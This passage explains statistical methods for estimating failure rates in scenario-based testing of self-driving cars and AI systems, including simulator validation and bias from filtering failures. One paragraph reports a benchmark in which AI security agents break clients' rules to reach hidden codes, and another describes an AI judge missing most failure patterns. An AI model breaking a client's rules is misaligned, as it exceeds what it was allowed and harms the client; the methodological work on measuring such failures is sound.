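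The same researchers also ran a *driver licensing test*, a fixed set of scenarios that emphasized risky ones. Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases, or 30%, but this figure doesn't measure how often it would crash in real cut-ins. The researchers left out cases that would have required harder braking than any human driver in their data had managed. They chose these exclusions before running the tests, so the results could not influence them. But the limit was based on how hard people had braked rather than how hard a car can brake, so some of the excluded cases may have been passable.

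### Probability of failure per scenario

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that scenario tests cannot support a safety claim without a link to the operational distribution. Testers can cover every category on a list of scenarios and still not know how likely the next journey is to end in a crash. The researchers propose measuring the *probability of failure per scenario*, or pfs, which is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. If testers divide the scenarios into classes, it is:

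pfs = Σ (failure probability in the class × share of the class in real use)

For the cut-in example, this gives 0.30 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999, which is again 0.13%.

A count of repaired faults cannot substitute for a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Repairing a hundred of those would help users less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

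They also compare two ways of finding a fault before release. Suppose the system has a single fault, which causes a failure in 0.1% of real scenarios, and testers have 1,000 tests. If they draw the tests at random from real use, the chance of missing the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If they instead divide the scenarios into 100 classes and run ten tests in each, the result depends on where the fault is:

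- If it lies in a rare class that makes up 0.2% of driving, half of the scenarios in that class fail. Ten tests miss the fault only 0.1% of the time.
- If it lies in a common class that makes up half of driving, only 0.2% of the scenarios in that class fail. Ten tests miss the fault 98% of the time.

Testing by class works better for faults in rare situations, while random testing works better for faults spread thinly over common ones.

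### Whether simulated and real rates agree

All these calculations assume that the system fails about as often in the simulator as in reality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the estimated failure rates in the two settings. Testers choose a tolerance and a confidence level in advance, and accept the simulator if the estimates differ by less than the tolerance with at least that confidence.

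In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator's rate must be within 2 percentage points of the road rate with 95% confidence. The difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, which gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After an improvement, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes.

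More simulation would hardly have helped the original version, because about 86% of the variance came from the 500 road scenarios. The same limit applies after the simulator has passed. In the example, another 50,000 simulated scenarios put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, but the road data alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge three further limits. The two rates can agree even if the failures are completely different, so the check does not replace a comparison of individual tests. It also works poorly for rare failures. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator that never produces one will match them. The check also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although missed hazards matter more than false alarms.

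### How filtering can make a system look safer

Filtering out spurious failures can make the estimated failure rate less accurate, because reviewers usually examine only the tests that failed, so they can lower the count but not raise it. Suppose 10,000 representative tests produce 20 reported failures, of which 10 are genuine, and the oracle misses another 5. The true rate is 0.15%. If the reviewers discard the 10 spurious failures and 2 genuine ones by mistake, they report 0.08%. Without filtering, they would have reported 0.20%, which is closer to the true rate and overstates the risk instead of understating it.

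In an extreme case, an automated judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language model checking customer transactions handled by other models recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. Testers can't correct for this by multiplying the judge's count by five, which would work only if it caught a random fifth of all failures. A judge that misses whole patterns may never report them, however often they occur, so a measured failure rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate. Only an independent check, such as people reviewing a random sample of passes, can reveal the difference between the two rates.

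Filtering also distorts the failure rate when it removes the failures in a category but keeps the passes. Suppose testers decide that cut-ins closer than 5 metres are unfair, and that 200 tests fit this description, of which 150 failed. If they delete only the 150 failures, the 50 passes still count in the system's favour. The rule has to remove all 200 tests or none. The 50 passes are also a reason to doubt the rule, because they show that some of these tests were passable.

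The right treatment depends on why a failure is spurious:

- **Impossible input:** remove every test that matches the rule, including the passes, because the situation never occurs in use.
- **Unavoidable collision:** keep the test in the total but do not count it against the system. Report it separately, since it belongs in an accident rate.
- **Simulator artefact:** repair the simulator and run the test again. Until then the result is unknown, because the system might have failed anyway.
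- **Wrong verdict:** keep the test and correct the verdict.

Testers should write these rules down before they see the results. If they need a new rule later, they can apply it to all tests and show the rate with and without it.

### Reporting bounds instead of one number

Some failures will remain undecided, like those covered by the nine autopilot rules that could not be settled from the aircraft handbook. A report can give a lower bound on the failure rate by treating all of these failures as spurious, and an upper bound by treating them all as genuine.

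*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents that look for security holes in a client's computer systems. Each of its 30 tasks has a hidden code that the agent can reach only by breaking the client's rules, so the share of runs in which the agent hands in the code is a lower bound on the violation rate. For the eight models tested, this share ranged from 4.4% to 32.2%. A language model then read the remaining runs and found 331 further violations, which raised the estimates to between 13% and 66%. The paper reports the verified and estimated figures separately, and treats corrections for the language model's mistakes as a sensitivity analysis. Because an agent must break the rules to succeed at any of the tasks, Caldwell and colleagues advise reading the rates as an upper limit for work in which a permitted route exists.

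The same idea also works with importance weights. Suppose the 1,505 failures in the cut-in example were raw results, and engineers have now reviewed them all.

| | Cut-ins | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Raw failures | 1,500 | 5 |
| Impossible tests removed | 1,000 (900 had failed) | 0 |
| Tests remaining | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures remaining | 600 | 5 |
| – unavoidable collisions | 190 | 0 |
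| – wrong verdicts | 10 | 1 |
| – undecided | 100 | 2 |
| – genuine | 300 | 2 |
| Lower bound (genuine only) | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| Upper bound (genuine and undecided) | 10% | 0.08% |
| Share in real use | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Multiplying each bound by the share in real use and adding the two columns gives a failure rate between 0.05% and 0.09%. Investigating the two undecided failures in ordinary driving next would do the most to narrow this range, because they account for 0.04 percentage points of it, compared with only 0.0025 for the hundred undecided cut-ins.

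These bounds account only for uncertainty about the undecided cases. With so few failures in ordinary driving, sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.01% to 0.21%. An error in the real shares would shift it further.

The upper bound of 0.09% also assumes that the oracle missed no failures. If engineers check 200 random passes from ordinary driving and find no missed failures, up to about 1.5% of the passes could still be wrong (at 95% confidence), which is many times the upper bound. This is a small worry for collisions, because a simulator can record every contact directly. But for a requirement such as "leave enough room for cyclists", testers would need to check thousands of passes before they could call 0.09% an upper bound.
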